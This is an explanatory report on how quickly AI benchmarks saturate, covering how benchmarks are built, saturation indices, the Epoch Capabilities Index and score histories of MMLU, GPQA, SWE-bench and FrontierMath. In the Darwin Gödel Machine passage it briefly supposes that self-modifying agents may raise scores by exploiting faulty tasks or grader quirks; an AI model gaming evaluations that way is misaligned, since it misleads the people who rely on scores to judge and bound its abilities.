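# How fast AI benchmarks saturate and what it costs to build harder ones

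## What benchmarks are for and what goes into building one

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers and developers use to compare AI systems. The rule turns each system's work into one number, usually the percentage of tasks solved. *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024), a review of benchmark quality, also requires that a community of researchers adopt the dataset and metric as its shared way of comparing methods. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and governments also use them, for instance under the European Union's AI Act.

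### An exam question and an agent task

The simplest kind of item is an exam question. Humanity's Last Exam (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is a set of 2,500 questions that the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI collected from academics around the world. One question is how many paired tendons are supported by a small bone embedded in the tendon sheet of a hummingbird's tail muscle. The model returns a number, and a second language model checks it against the stored answer. All the questions are closed, meaning that each has one short answer that experts accept as correct.

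In an agent task, the model uses tools over many steps to produce a piece of work, and a grader inspects the result. The standard example is *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which takes its problems from GitHub, a site where programmers share and maintain code. The model receives a bug report or feature request of about 195 words and the program's source code, on average 438,000 lines in some 3,000 files. It has to produce a patch, which is a file of edits. The grader applies the patch and runs the program's tests. At least one test failed before the human programmer's fix and passed after it; a median of 51 others check that existing functions still work. In 2023 the models saw a few retrieved files and wrote the patch in one go. Later systems get a command line and a file editor, so they can search the code, run it and revise their edits.

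That difference lies in the harness, the software that gives a model its tools, memory and limits during a test. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* explains that agents are harder to evaluate than a model that gives one answer, because they call tools, change the state of their environment and adapt to intermediate results. In Anthropic's internal experiments on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of agents' coding, scores differed by 6 percentage points between the setups with the most and the least computing resources.

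### What people use the scores for

Benchmarks are routinely used to rank models. Ranking requires headroom, the gap between the best current score and the highest score the benchmark allows. Without headroom, the leaderboard still lists models in order, but the order is mostly chance. This has happened to MMLU, a broad academic exam from 2020. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that frontier models since 2024 have all scored within about five points of each other on it, a range narrow enough for noise to explain. Reuel and colleagues recommend that a benchmark reliably detect an improvement of 1%, which is a demanding standard. For two models near 90%, the 95% margin of error on the difference between their scores is about 1.96 × √(2 × 0.9 × 0.1 / n), where n is the number of questions. That margin shrinks to one point only at roughly 7,000 questions,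 almost three times the size of Humanity's Last Exam.

A low score can also be reassuring. If a model fails at tasks that are easier than some dangerous activity, it presumably cannot manage the activity either, so the score puts an upper bound on what the model can do. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026), a personal essay by a researcher at METR, a Berkeley group that measures AI capabilities, notes that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI partly justify their release decisions with such bounds. Once a model reaches the maximum score, the benchmark no longer provides an upper bound. This removes one argument for the model's safety but does not show that the model is dangerous. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, therefore asks for evaluations that can rule serious risks in as well as out.

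The bound also fails earlier than the ranking, because it depends on the hardest tasks alone. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines METR's measure, the 50% time horizon, as the length of task, in the time skilled people need for it, that a model completes half the time. Estimating that length requires tasks that the model fails. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, solved all but a dozen or so of METR's tasks, and Lee reports that its estimated time horizon was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The model was plainly better than its predecessors, so the ranking still held, but an upper limit of 66 hours offers little reassurance. According to the METR researcher's essay, the model also reached the top of Anthropic's internal tests for automated research, so the company relied instead on asking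 16 of its researchers whether the model could do an entry-level colleague's job, and they said it could not.

Benchmarks also serve as targets. Vanessa Parli of Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, in Stanford HAI's *AI Benchmarks Hit Saturation* (2023), calls a benchmark a goal for the AI system to hit, and developers work towards it. Some systems now use benchmark results to improve themselves. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that starts with a single coding agent and keeps an archive of its descendants. In each round the program picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring. The parent reads the logs of its own benchmark runs, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The altered agent then takes the benchmark and joins the archive if it can still edit code. Over 80 rounds, the score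 on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of SWE-bench that people had checked for solvable tasks, rose from 20% to 50%.

The method depends on an explicit assumption by Zhang and colleagues that a higher score means better coding, and so a better ability to self-modify. If every variant scores 98%, choosing between them is nearly random, and a change that still raises the score may well exploit a faulty task or a quirk of the grader. *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026), a later system that follows the same evaluation protocol, requires agents on one of its two benchmarks to solve more than 40% of a 10-task set before they take a larger test. Once every agent clears 40%, this gate filters out nothing. Both systems judge agents on tasks that people wrote or selected, so the supply of unsolved tasks limits how long self-improvement can usefully continue.

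### When a benchmark counts as saturated

People use "saturated" in at least three senses. It can mean that the best model has matched the human baseline, which is the measured performance (or completion time) of people on the same tasks. It can also mean that a model scores close to 100%, or that the top models' scores are no longer statistically distinguishable. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) found no agreed definition in the literature, and any claim about how long benchmarks last depends on which definition is used.

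The table uses an invented benchmark of 1,000 questions on which experts average 80%. The fifth column gives the smallest difference between two models' scores that exceeds sampling noise at the 95% level.

| Months after release | Best model | Fifth-best model | Gap | Gap needed | Event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 18% | 12 | 3.7 | |
| 6 | 62% | 48% | 14 | 4.3 | |
| 12 | 82% | 74% | 8 | 3.6 | Best model passes the experts |
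| 18 | 91% | 89.5% | 1.5 | 2.6 | Top five no longer separable |
| 24 | 96% | 95% | 1 | 1.8 | Best model passes 95% |

The same test lasted 12, 18 or 24 months, depending on the criterion. At month 12, models had reached human level, but the test still ranked them well. Akhtar and colleagues reject the human-level criterion for this reason and because human baselines are often missing or inconsistently measured. The near-perfect criterion can also fail, because the highest achievable score may be below 100%. Lee notes that about 6.5% of MMLU's questions contain errors, so a legitimate score cannot go much above 93% and would never reach a 95% threshold.

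Whether a benchmark can separate two systems statistically depends on how many questions it has. With 100 questions instead of 1,000, the gap needed to separate them at month 12 would be 11.4 points, and the top five systems would already be tied with the best score at 82%. Akhtar and colleagues call a tie below the ceiling *stagnation*, since a new type of model may break it. They reserve *saturation* for ties near the ceiling and build a numerical index on this idea. For comparing benchmarks, the most useful definition of saturation is the point at which a benchmark no longer separates the best systems because their scores cluster near its ceiling. A benchmark's useful life then runs from its release to its saturation or withdrawal, though it can end sooner if the benchmark is used to establish an upper bound, as METR's case showed.

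### How a benchmark gets built

Builders first choose a domain, where they face two conflicting demands. The tasks must defeat current models, yet, as Jimenez and colleagues put it, the answers must be easy to verify. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes the recipe that used to satisfy both, which was text-only, easily graded tasks that experts can do within hours and AI systems cannot. Epoch, a research institute that builds benchmarks itself, calls this recipe obsolete. Builders now have to give up at least one of its ingredients by using images, much longer tasks, outputs that are hard to grade, or problems beyond any human expert, which generally takes more time and money.

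Humanity's Last Exam used prizes and co-authorship to attract nearly 1,000 contributors from more than 500 institutions. Each contributor wrote a question, its answer and a detailed solution, and the question had to be unambiguous and hard to answer with a web search. SWE-bench took its problems and solutions from programmers' existing work, filtering about 90,000 proposed code changes down to 2,294 tasks.

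Every task also needs a grader, and for agent tasks, designing the grader may take as much thought as designing the task. The grader has to accept every correct solution, including ones its author didn't anticipate, and reject everything else. Benchmark builders need some version of it early, because they can't tell whether a model solves a task until they can score its attempt.

Once they have tasks and answers, builders remove the tasks that current models can already do. Phan and colleagues logged over 70,000 attempts at submitting a question, which yielded about 13,000 questions that stumped the models and went on to human review. The low scores at release were therefore partly by design, as they acknowledge. The filter removes only what the models available at the time can solve, so if a stronger model appears during review, some of the surviving questions become easy before the benchmark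 is released.

Reviewers catch wrong answers, ambiguity and questions that are hard for bad reasons. For Humanity's Last Exam, reviewers with graduate degrees gave each question one to three reviews and helped its author improve it. Organisers and expert reviewers then approved the final selection in a second round. If the builders want a human baseline, they measure it after review. Kwa and colleagues timed people with relevant expertise as they did the tasks, which takes far more work than asking experts to estimate how long a task would take.

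Finally, developers pilot the complete test on several models to find broken tasks and harness faults. In Epoch AI's podcast discussion *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, Greg Burnham, who leads benchmarking at Epoch, recommends starting much earlier, by trying a sample task by hand on a current coding agent before building anything around it. This advice fits the experience of his colleague Tom Adamczewski, who built MirrorCode, a benchmark in which a model must recreate an existing program without seeing its source code. AI systems had mastered many of his early tasks before the benchmark came out.

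Before release, builders also decide what to publish. Public tasks can end up in the training data of later models, a problem called contamination, and a model may then recall an answer it was supposed to work out. Many builders therefore withhold some tasks or answers as a private test set, so that developers cannot train on them. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 public questions and a private set for checking whether models have merely fitted the public ones.

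### Lead time and useful life

Many people can do some of this work in parallel. Contributors can write tasks and graders at the same time, reviewers can divide the tasks among themselves, and different experts can take the baseline on different tasks. Other steps have to happen in order. The domain has to be chosen before recruitment starts, a task has to be written before anyone can filter it, and a baseline is worth little if review later changes the task. Shared infrastructure can hold up every step that depends on it, and so can a single person. Burnham, for example, reviews every problem in Epoch's collection of unsolved mathematics himself, though he says that ideas for suitable problems are the scarcer input. Long tasks add a delay that hiring cannot remove, because a task of 160 working hours takes one expert four full-time weeks, however many others are working on other tasks.

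Lead time is the calendar time from the decision to build a benchmark to its first usable result. If S months of the work are sequential and P person-months can be divided, k people need about S + P/k months. More money raises k but does not reduce S. Running the finished benchmark is a separate cost. An exam question needs one answer and a quick check, but Jimenez and colleagues warned that the computing for SWE-bench could be expensive, so they also offered a 300-task version.

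Kwa and colleagues estimate that the time horizon has doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. At that rate, if a builder sets a benchmark's difficulty by today's best model and takes seven months to finish it, the best models at release will handle tasks twice as long. The METR researcher warns in the essay that benchmarks risk saturating before they are complete. Burnham is less worried, because even a benchmark that models solve on the day of release replaces a vague impression of progress with a number. His argument holds for describing what AI can do, but such a benchmark doesn't help someone who needs an upper bound on its abilities.

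The field can have a usable test at all times even if benchmarks take longer to build than they last. If a benchmark takes 12 months to build and lasts 6, two projects with staggered start dates can keep one available, provided that each team designs for models that do not exist yet and somebody pays for a new test every 6 months. The question to settle is whether the useful life of benchmarks is shrinking faster than builders can produce replacements.

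## What statistics across many benchmarks show

The broad studies so far show how common saturation is, which features of a benchmark are associated with it, and how quickly models' scores improve. None of them quite compares how long benchmarks from different years lasted, which would show whether useful lives are shrinking.

### Early counts

The best-known chart of benchmark saturation is the opening one in *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021), a paper about a platform where people write test items that current models get wrong. It plots the best scores on popular benchmarks over time, scaled so that the first score on each benchmark is −1 and human performance is 0. If the first model got 60% and people get 90%, a later model at 75% is plotted at −0.5. Models took decades to pass human performance on older benchmarks but only a few years on newer ones. GLUE, a collection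 of language tasks from 2018, saturated within a year, and by 2021 models already led the leaderboard of its successor, SuperGLUE.

Kiela and three co-authors updated the chart in 2023 for Contextual AI, a language-model company. Models were again approaching human level quickly on the newer benchmarks, though the curves were slightly less steep. Kiela's team attributed the gentler slopes to researchers having begun to give models few or no examples of a task. So the steepness of such curves depends partly on how researchers run the test.

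The chart has two weaknesses as evidence of how long benchmarks stay useful. It covers a few well-known benchmarks that its makers picked, and it marks when models outscore people, not when a benchmark stops distinguishing between models. Kiela and colleagues themselves warn that benchmarks define human performance narrowly and that models with "super-human" scores still failed on simple challenge examples.

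*Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva et al., 2022) covers 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and language processing from Papers With Code, a public repository of results. Only 51% of these had results from three or more dates. The rest had so few reported scores that saturation can hardly be assessed.

Ott and colleagues used a self-organising map, a type of neural network, to group curves of record benchmark scores over time by shape. They included benchmarks with at least five record scores spread over at least a year. This gave 1,079 curves from 654 benchmarks, since one benchmark can have several metrics. Of these curves, 460 rose steadily, 378 climbed early and then flattened, and 241 stayed flat for a while and then jumped.

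The method doesn't support reading the 378 (35%) as the saturated share, because Ott and colleagues rescaled every curve to run from its own lowest score to its own highest. A benchmark on which progress stalled at 60% therefore looks the same as one that stalled at 99%. They list three reasons for a flat curve: the technology is stuck, researchers have lost interest, or scores have hit the ceiling. Missing data is a fourth, since they estimated from a sample of 365 papers that the repository held only about a third of all record-setting results. The 241 late jumps also show that progress often resumes after a plateau. Ott and colleagues concluded that rapid flattening was especially marked in recent years, but this is weak evidence that benchmarks' useful lives are shrinking, because the flat curves mix all four causes.

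### An index of saturation

Akhtar and colleagues tried to define saturation numerically, which the earlier work had not done. They collected 190 benchmarks from 61 reports that major AI developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept those that appeared in at least five reports and had public documentation, a clear scoring procedure, text-only tasks and a reasonably current leaderboard. They added two candidates from a search of highly cited papers and used targeted searches to fill gaps, for example in multilingual tests. The final set has 60 benchmarks, between 1 and 114 months old, and 23 researchers helped record their properties.

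This procedure favours benchmarks that caught on. If models beat a test so quickly that developers stopped reporting it, the test might never have reached five reports.

The index uses the best score s₁, the fifth-best score s₅ and the number of questions n:

- SE(s) = √( s(1 − s) / n_eff ), where n_eff = √n by default
- SE_Δ = √( SE(s₁)² + SE(s₅)² )
- R_norm = (s₁ − s₅) / SE_Δ
- S = exp(−R_norm²)

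The first line is the usual sampling error of a percentage, with the effective sample size, n_eff, in place of n. The second is the error on the difference between two scores. R_norm is the gap between the first- and fifth-place models divided by that error. S is 1 if those two models tie and falls towards 0 as the gap grows. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation very high when S is at least 0.9, high from 0.7 to 0.9, moderate from 0.3 to 0.7, low from 0.01 to 0.3, and very low below that.

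Akhtar and colleagues take the unusual step of replacing n, the number of questions, with its square root, so a test of 10,000 questions is treated as if it had 100. They do this because their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand. With the full n, the biggest benchmarks would have tiny errors and an index close to zero almost regardless of their scores. That is a reasonable argument for shrinking n, but not for using the square root in particular.

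The choice of n_eff can move a benchmark from very high to low saturation even when the scores stay the same. Take a benchmark with 198 questions on which the best model scores 95% and the fifth-best 92%, a difference of about six questions. The two values of s(1 − s) add up to 0.0475 + 0.0736 = 0.1211. By default, n_eff is √198 ≈ 14.1, so SE_Δ = √(0.1211 / 14.1) ≈ 0.093. R_norm is then 0.03 / 0.093 ≈ 0.32 and S ≈ 0.90, which is very high saturation. If n_eff is 198 instead, SE_Δ drops to about 0.025, R_norm rises to 1.21 and S falls to about 0.23, which is low saturation.

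Akhtar and colleagues publish the inputs for five real benchmarks. The last column below repeats their calculation with the full n, which is the same as raising the default S to the power √n.

| Benchmark | Questions | Gap between first and fifth (points) | S, default | S, full n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | under 0.001 |
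| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 | under 0.001 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | under 0.001 |

The change largely preserves the ranking but alters most of the labels, both in the five cases above and across the whole set. The two versions of the index have a rank correlation of 0.92, but only 11 of the 60 benchmarks (18.3%) keep their label. Akhtar and colleagues point out that most changes are to a neighbouring label, though among the five cases this is true only of LiveBench and Humanity's Last Exam. Their study is therefore decent evidence about which benchmarks are more compressed at the top than others, but much weaker evidence about how many are saturated, because that number depends on a setting with no agreed value.

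Using the full n would not fix the problem. The full-n version rates saturation as low on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, even though the top five models all score between 98.2% and 99.2% and have almost no room to improve. The labels also match poorly with significance testing. A gap is significant at the 95% level when R_norm exceeds 1.96, which corresponds to S of about 0.02, so nearly the whole "low" band describes benchmarks whose first and fifth models are statistically tied. In the 198-question example, the gap would have to reach about 4.8 points to be significant, even with the full n.

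Another limitation is that the index is high for both stagnation and saturation. LiveBench has the highest index of the five benchmarks, although its best score is only about 79%. The formula has no term for headroom because Akhtar and colleagues use the best observed score as a stand-in for the ceiling.

### What the 60 benchmarks show

With the default settings, saturation is high or very high on 29 of the 60 benchmarks, and very high on 14 of those. Given how the index works, the safest reading is that the leading models' scores had bunched together by late 2025 on about half of the widely reported text benchmarks. Some of these benchmarks, like LiveBench, still had room for higher scores.

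Older benchmarks are somewhat more saturated. The share with high or very high saturation is 42.9% among those released within the past 24 months and 54.5% among those older than 60 months, and the average index rises from 0.51 to 0.60. The trend is not statistically significant, as Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge. Even if all 60 benchmarks were split evenly between these two age groups, the 95% margin of error on the difference in shares would be about 25 points, more than twice the observed difference of 11.6 points.

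The paper attributes the age effect to developers repeatedly optimising against a fixed target until the leading models converge. A simpler explanation is that models have become better at nearly everything, so any test gets easier with time, even one that nobody optimises for. The data fit both explanations, and the paper states that its analysis does not identify the cause.

Test-set size is the other consistent predictor, and larger benchmarks are less saturated. Part of this follows from the formula, because R_norm grows with the fourth root of n. A benchmark with top scores of 95% and 92% would have an index of 0.93 with 100 questions and 0.48 with 10,000. So builders can't tell from this result whether models take longer to master a large test than a small one.

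Some evidence suggests that expert curation slows saturation. Benchmarks that experts put together were less saturated than crowdsourced ones of comparable age, but the crowdsourced ones are older overall, and there are few close matches among the 60 benchmarks. Akhtar and colleagues give ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, as an example of an expert-made test that stayed unsaturated despite long exposure. However, that example no longer holds. Their own conference slides of June 2026 use the first version of ARC-AGI to illustrate a plateau that a new type of model broke, and the ARC Prize Foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) reports a verified score of 97.5% for Claude Opus 5 on that version.

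Public and private benchmarks had similar levels of saturation, which contradicts the common advice to keep test sets private. The slides list private test sets among the safeguards that do not work. However, only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private. If two of those four were saturated, a 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from roughly 7% to 93%, so the comparison could have missed even a very large benefit. Still, keeping the answers secret isn't enough by itself, since it doesn't stop models from getting better at the task.

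Several other expected effects disappeared once the researchers looked at age. Multilingual benchmarks seemed less saturated than English-only ones, but they were also newer, with an average age of 33 months compared with 49. Heavily cited benchmarks were more saturated, but the age-adjusted correlation was 0.22 and not significant. Benchmarks with known quality problems were both more saturated and older. Asking for free-form answers instead of multiple choice made no visible difference to saturation.

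These statistics don't show whether benchmarks now saturate faster than they used to, because the data cover only one point in time. Suppose one benchmark came out in 2019 and another in 2024, and both are saturated in late 2025. The newer one saturated in less than two years, but the older one may have taken one year or six, and we can't tell which from its late-2025 scores. A proper test would compute the index for every benchmark at the same age, say 18 months after release, and then compare the results by release year. This would require dated scores, which Akhtar and colleagues name as a task for future work.

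The small difference in saturation between young and old benchmarks is compatible with newer benchmarks saturating faster. If all benchmarks saturated slowly and at the same pace, few of those under two years old would be saturated, but 42.9% in this sample were. However, a fast, constant pace would produce the same figure, and so might builders choosing easier starting points.

### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

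A different approach is to measure the speed of the models directly and treat each benchmark as a marker that they pass. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a collaboration between Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, fit one equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks:

score = σ( α_b (C_m − D_b) ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C_m is the capability of model m, and D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b. When the two are equal, the expected score is 50%. The slope α_b determines how quickly the score changes around that point, and it reflects how widely the benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty. All the capabilities, difficulties and slopes are fitted together so that the predicted scores match the real ones as closely as possible. The fit doesn't use dates or computing budgets.

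The method needs models to have taken overlapping sets of tests, but not every model has to take every test. The 1,324 scores fill only about a fifth of the possible combinations. Suppose an old model gets 60% on an easy benchmark and almost nothing on a medium one, while a new model gets nearly 100% on both and 50% on a hard one. No single test compares the two well. But if a third model, released between them, has informative scores on all three benchmarks, its results determine how far apart the tests are in difficulty, and therefore how far apart the other two models are in ability.

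This keeps a saturated benchmark useful. The new model's score near 100% on the easy test shows only that its capability is far above the test's level, but the old model's 60% is as informative as when it was tested, and it anchors the early part of the trend. Without the easy test, the record of progress would go back only as far as the tests that today's models still fail.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, a continuously updated version of this scale, sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Two benchmarks of equal average difficulty can have very different useful lives if scores rise faster with capability on one than on the other. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. On ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21, a model needs about 13 more points of capability to go from 20% to 80%. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning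 problems with a slope of 0.08, it needs about 35. An Epoch AI data insight of September 2026 estimates that the best models gain 14 points a year. At that rate, they would go from 20% to 80% in 11 months on ARC-AGI and in two and a half years on WeirdML.

Ho and colleagues point out that several benchmarks saturating in quick succession doesn't prove that progress has sped up. The tests may have been close together in difficulty, or steep, meaning that a small gain in capability raises scores a lot. Their capability scale measures progress more directly. In the best fit, frontier models gained 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and 0.69 afterward (GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 are about 0.55 units apart). If builders had kept making benchmarks with the same slopes and the same initial distance from the best model, the faster rate would have meant that benchmarks stayed useful for about half as long.

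That is the best statistical evidence in these studies that benchmarks' useful lives are shrinking, though it is indirect. The acceleration, a factor of 1.95, is just short of the doubling that Ho and colleagues required for a detection. When they ran their method on simulated data with no acceleration, it still detected one 38% of the time on average. But they note that METR's time horizons show a similar change in 2024, with the doubling time falling from seven months to four.

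### Why the scale still needs new tests

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes the index as "saturation-proof". This is fair for comparing past models, but at the frontier it holds only while there are benchmarks that the best models have not yet mastered. Under the equation above, a model whose ECI score rises from 140 to 150 goes from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. A rise from 165 to 175 moves the ARC-AGI score only from 98.4% to 99.8%, a difference that a few faulty questions could hide.

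The standard way to express this loss in educational testing is the item information curve, which a reader brought up in a comment on the LessWrong post *A benchmark is a sensor*. The curve plots how precisely a question measures people at each level of ability. In the two-parameter model that Epoch borrowed, the information is α²p(1 − p), where p is the chance of a correct answer. A question that a model gets right 99% of the time provides about a twenty-fifth of the information of one that it gets right half the time.

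Epoch AI includes a model in its index only if at least four of the model's scores lie between 10% and 90%, after adjusting for guessing and similar effects. The index draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, so a future model that scored above 90% on 38 of them would have at most three scores in that range and be excluded.

New benchmarks also take time to become useful on the scale. When nearly every model scores close to zero on a test, the scores don't show whether it is hard or extremely hard. Ho and colleagues think their difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks, which are also the most uncertain, are probably too high for this reason. The difficulty becomes clear only when some models begin to succeed, and by then part of the benchmark's useful life is over.

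Replacing the tests can also change what the scale measures. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) describes the informative benchmarks at any given time as a "moving battery", which complicates comparisons across years. If the tests that separated models in 2021 were mostly about reading and common sense and the current ones are mostly about coding, then ten points in each period may stand for different kinds of improvement, which a single capability number hides. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on SWE-bench Verified than their overall capability predicted, and that several did worse on GeoBench, which uses images. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, an extension by outside researchers, replaces the single number with four skills, partly because no single order of difficulty can fit the fact that some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for models.

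Measuring several skills separately takes more data than giving each model a single capability score, because each skill needs its own benchmarks in the informative range. Even a single score requires at least four benchmarks at a time on which the best models score between 10% and 90%. At a rate of 14 points a year on the capability scale, a benchmark with a slope as steep as ARC-AGI's stays in the 10% to 90% range for about a year and a half.

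## How long the best-known benchmarks lasted

This section uses score histories to measure how long individual benchmarks lasted. It treats a benchmark's useful life as ending in the month when someone first publishes a score of 90% or more, or when the publisher withdraws the benchmark, whichever comes first. It counts scores from harnesses that use only general-purpose features and excludes scores from harnesses built for that one benchmark. The 90% threshold is a stand-in for saturation. Testing directly for ties at the top would require dated scores for the fifth-best model, which are too rare.

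The table runs to late November 2026.

| Benchmark | Release | Best score at release | First score above 50% | Saturation or withdrawal | Useful life (months) | Change of tasks or harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | Nov 2019 | 0% (GPT-3, 2020) | Dec 2024 | Dec 2025 | 73 | Contest entries excluded |
| MMLU | Sep 2020 | 44% | Dec 2021 | Dec 2023 | 39 | 90% score used 32 attempts per question |
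| SWE-bench, full set | Oct 2023 | 2% | Not before Verified replaced it | Neither | No end date | Single patches, later agents |
| GPQA Diamond | Nov 2023 | 39% | Mar 2024 | Nov 2025 | 24 | None of note |
| SWE-bench Verified | Aug 2024 | 33% | Late 2024 | Feb 2026 (withdrawn) | 18 | 500 checked tasks from the full set |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Jan 2025 | 8% | Jul 2025 | Neither | 22 so far | 50% score was text-only, with tools |
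| ARC-AGI-2 | Mar 2025 | Under 5% | Dec 2025 | Jul 2026 | 16 | Contest entries excluded |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Jul 2025 | About 5% | Mid-2026 | Sep 2026 | 14 | Corrected tasks, larger token budget |
| SWE-bench Pro | Sep 2025 | 23% | Dec 2025 | Neither by Apr 2026 | At least 7 | Developers use their own harnesses |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Mar 2026 | 0.5% | Sep 2026 | Sep 2026 | 5 | Still unsaturated on the stricter harness |

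### MMLU and GPQA Diamond

MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and random guessing scores 25%. GPT-3 scored 43.9% when the test came out in September 2020. DeepMind reported 60% for its Gopher model in December 2021, and OpenAI reported 86.4% for GPT-4 in March 2023.

Google then announced 90.0% for Gemini Ultra in December 2023, using an unusual procedure in which the model produced 32 answers to each question and took the majority answer when enough of them agreed. In the usual setup, where a model sees five solved examples and answers once, Gemini Ultra scored 83.7%, which is below GPT-4. Models passed 90% with one answer per question only in 2024, so counting only single-answer scores would add at least half a year to the time MMLU lasted. By September 2026, the results table in *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch page for that model, had no MMLU row.

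GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, PhD-level experts get 65%, and skilled non-experts get 34% even with web access. GPT-4 scored about 39% when the benchmark was released in November 2023, and Claude 3 Opus passed 50% four months later. OpenAI's o1 reached about 78% in September 2024, and o3 reached 87.7% that December. No model passed 90% until November 2025, when Google reported 91.9% for Gemini 3 Pro.

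This history explains why people disagree about when GPQA saturated. One date given is around early 2025, when models had clearly overtaken the experts and o3 was approaching 90%. Greg Burnham argued on Epoch AI's podcast that the benchmark was "only really saturated in winter of 2025", two years after its makers wrote it. He acknowledged a big jump with o1 but said models still had room to improve after that. Burnham's date is better for comparing models.

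Models have almost no room left to improve on GPQA. LLM Reference, a site that collects benchmark results, lists Gemini 4 Argon first at 96.4%, or seven wrong answers out of 198, from a run by Epoch in October 2026. In September, the first and fifth models on the *GPQA Diamond* results page of Vals AI, a company that tests models, were 1.5 points apart, or three questions. The gap would need to be about 4.4 points to exceed sampling noise. Vals AI has archived the benchmark and no longer runs it on new models.

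The harness hardly affects GPQA scores. OpenAI reported 96.0% for GPT-6 Astra, and Artificial Analysis got 96.3%. Memory and tools can't help much because each question takes only one answer.

### SWE-bench and its successors

SWE-bench scores depend heavily on the harness, the software around the model. In October 2023, Jimenez and colleagues reported that Claude 2 fixed 1.96% of the problems without an agent harness. OpenAI later compared published results for GPT-4 on the 300-task version and found that scores ranged from 2.7% with an early retrieval setup to 28.3% with an agent harness. Much of the early progress on SWE-bench therefore came from better harnesses.

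The choice of tasks also had a large effect on scores. In August 2024 OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 of the original tasks. GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the subset and 16% of the full set with the same kind of harness, so joining the two series into one curve would show a doubling with no change of model. Developers then mostly reported Verified scores. The full set has no meaningful saturation date because it fell out of use while the best systems were still failing most of its tasks.

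Scores on SWE-bench Verified passed 50% within about three months of its release. Progress then slowed, and according to OpenAI the record rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026. Several leading models were within a point of each other at about 80%. In February, OpenAI withdrew its support for the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, after an audit found faulty tests and signs that models had seen some of the problems in training.

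This case shows a weakness of the 90% threshold, because Verified had stopped being a good way to separate the top models before any of them reached 90%. Anthropic reported 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, so the threshold alone would give Verified a life of 20 months instead of 18. The difference is small only because a much stronger model arrived soon after the withdrawal.

Scale AI released SWE-bench Pro in September 2025 with longer tasks drawn from more complex codebases. GPT-5 initially scored 23.3%, OpenAI reported 55.6% for GPT-5.2 in December, and Anthropic reported 77.8% for Mythos Preview in April 2026. Scores on Pro rose in seven months through roughly the same range that took well over a year on SWE-bench Verified. Developers ran these tests with their own harnesses, so some of the rise may not come from the models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra page has six rows of coding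 results, none from any version of SWE-bench.

### FrontierMath Tier 4

FrontierMath consists of original mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. The hardest questions in Tier 4, its most difficult part, take a specialist several days, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Epoch released 50 Tier 4 problems in July 2025 and kept 48 of them private. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) puts the best score at launch at about 5%. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives Grok 4 a score of 2% in July 2025, although network errors affected eight of its 48 answers.

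Scores on Tier 4 of the FrontierMath benchmark rose steadily at first. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, a report on several intensive runs in autumn 2025, found that GPT-5 Pro solved six problems, or 13%. It also solved six in a second run, for a total of eight different problems across the two runs. Gemini 3 Pro reached 19% in November. By March 2026, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, GPT-5.4 Pro had reached 38% on Tier 4 and 50% on the easier tiers, which Epoch released in November 2024.

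Two changes make the early and late scores hard to compare. In November 2025 Epoch AI let models use ten times as many tokens (pieces of text) on each problem, because they were increasingly running out. In June 2026 it released the corrected second version, which fixed 12 of the Tier 4 problems and removed 7. All later scores cover the 41 private problems that remained. OpenAI's table lists Claude Fable 5 at 87.8% on this version and GPT-6 Astra at 97.6%, or 40 of the 41 problems.

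The correction could account for a large part of the jump. GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% was 18 of 48 problems. If all 19 faulty problems were in the private set and the model got no credit for any of them, it solved 18 of 29 sound problems, or 62%. That is an upper bound, since models sometimes get credit on a faulty problem. A rise from 62% to 97.6% in six months is still fast, but it is much smaller than the published rise from 38%.

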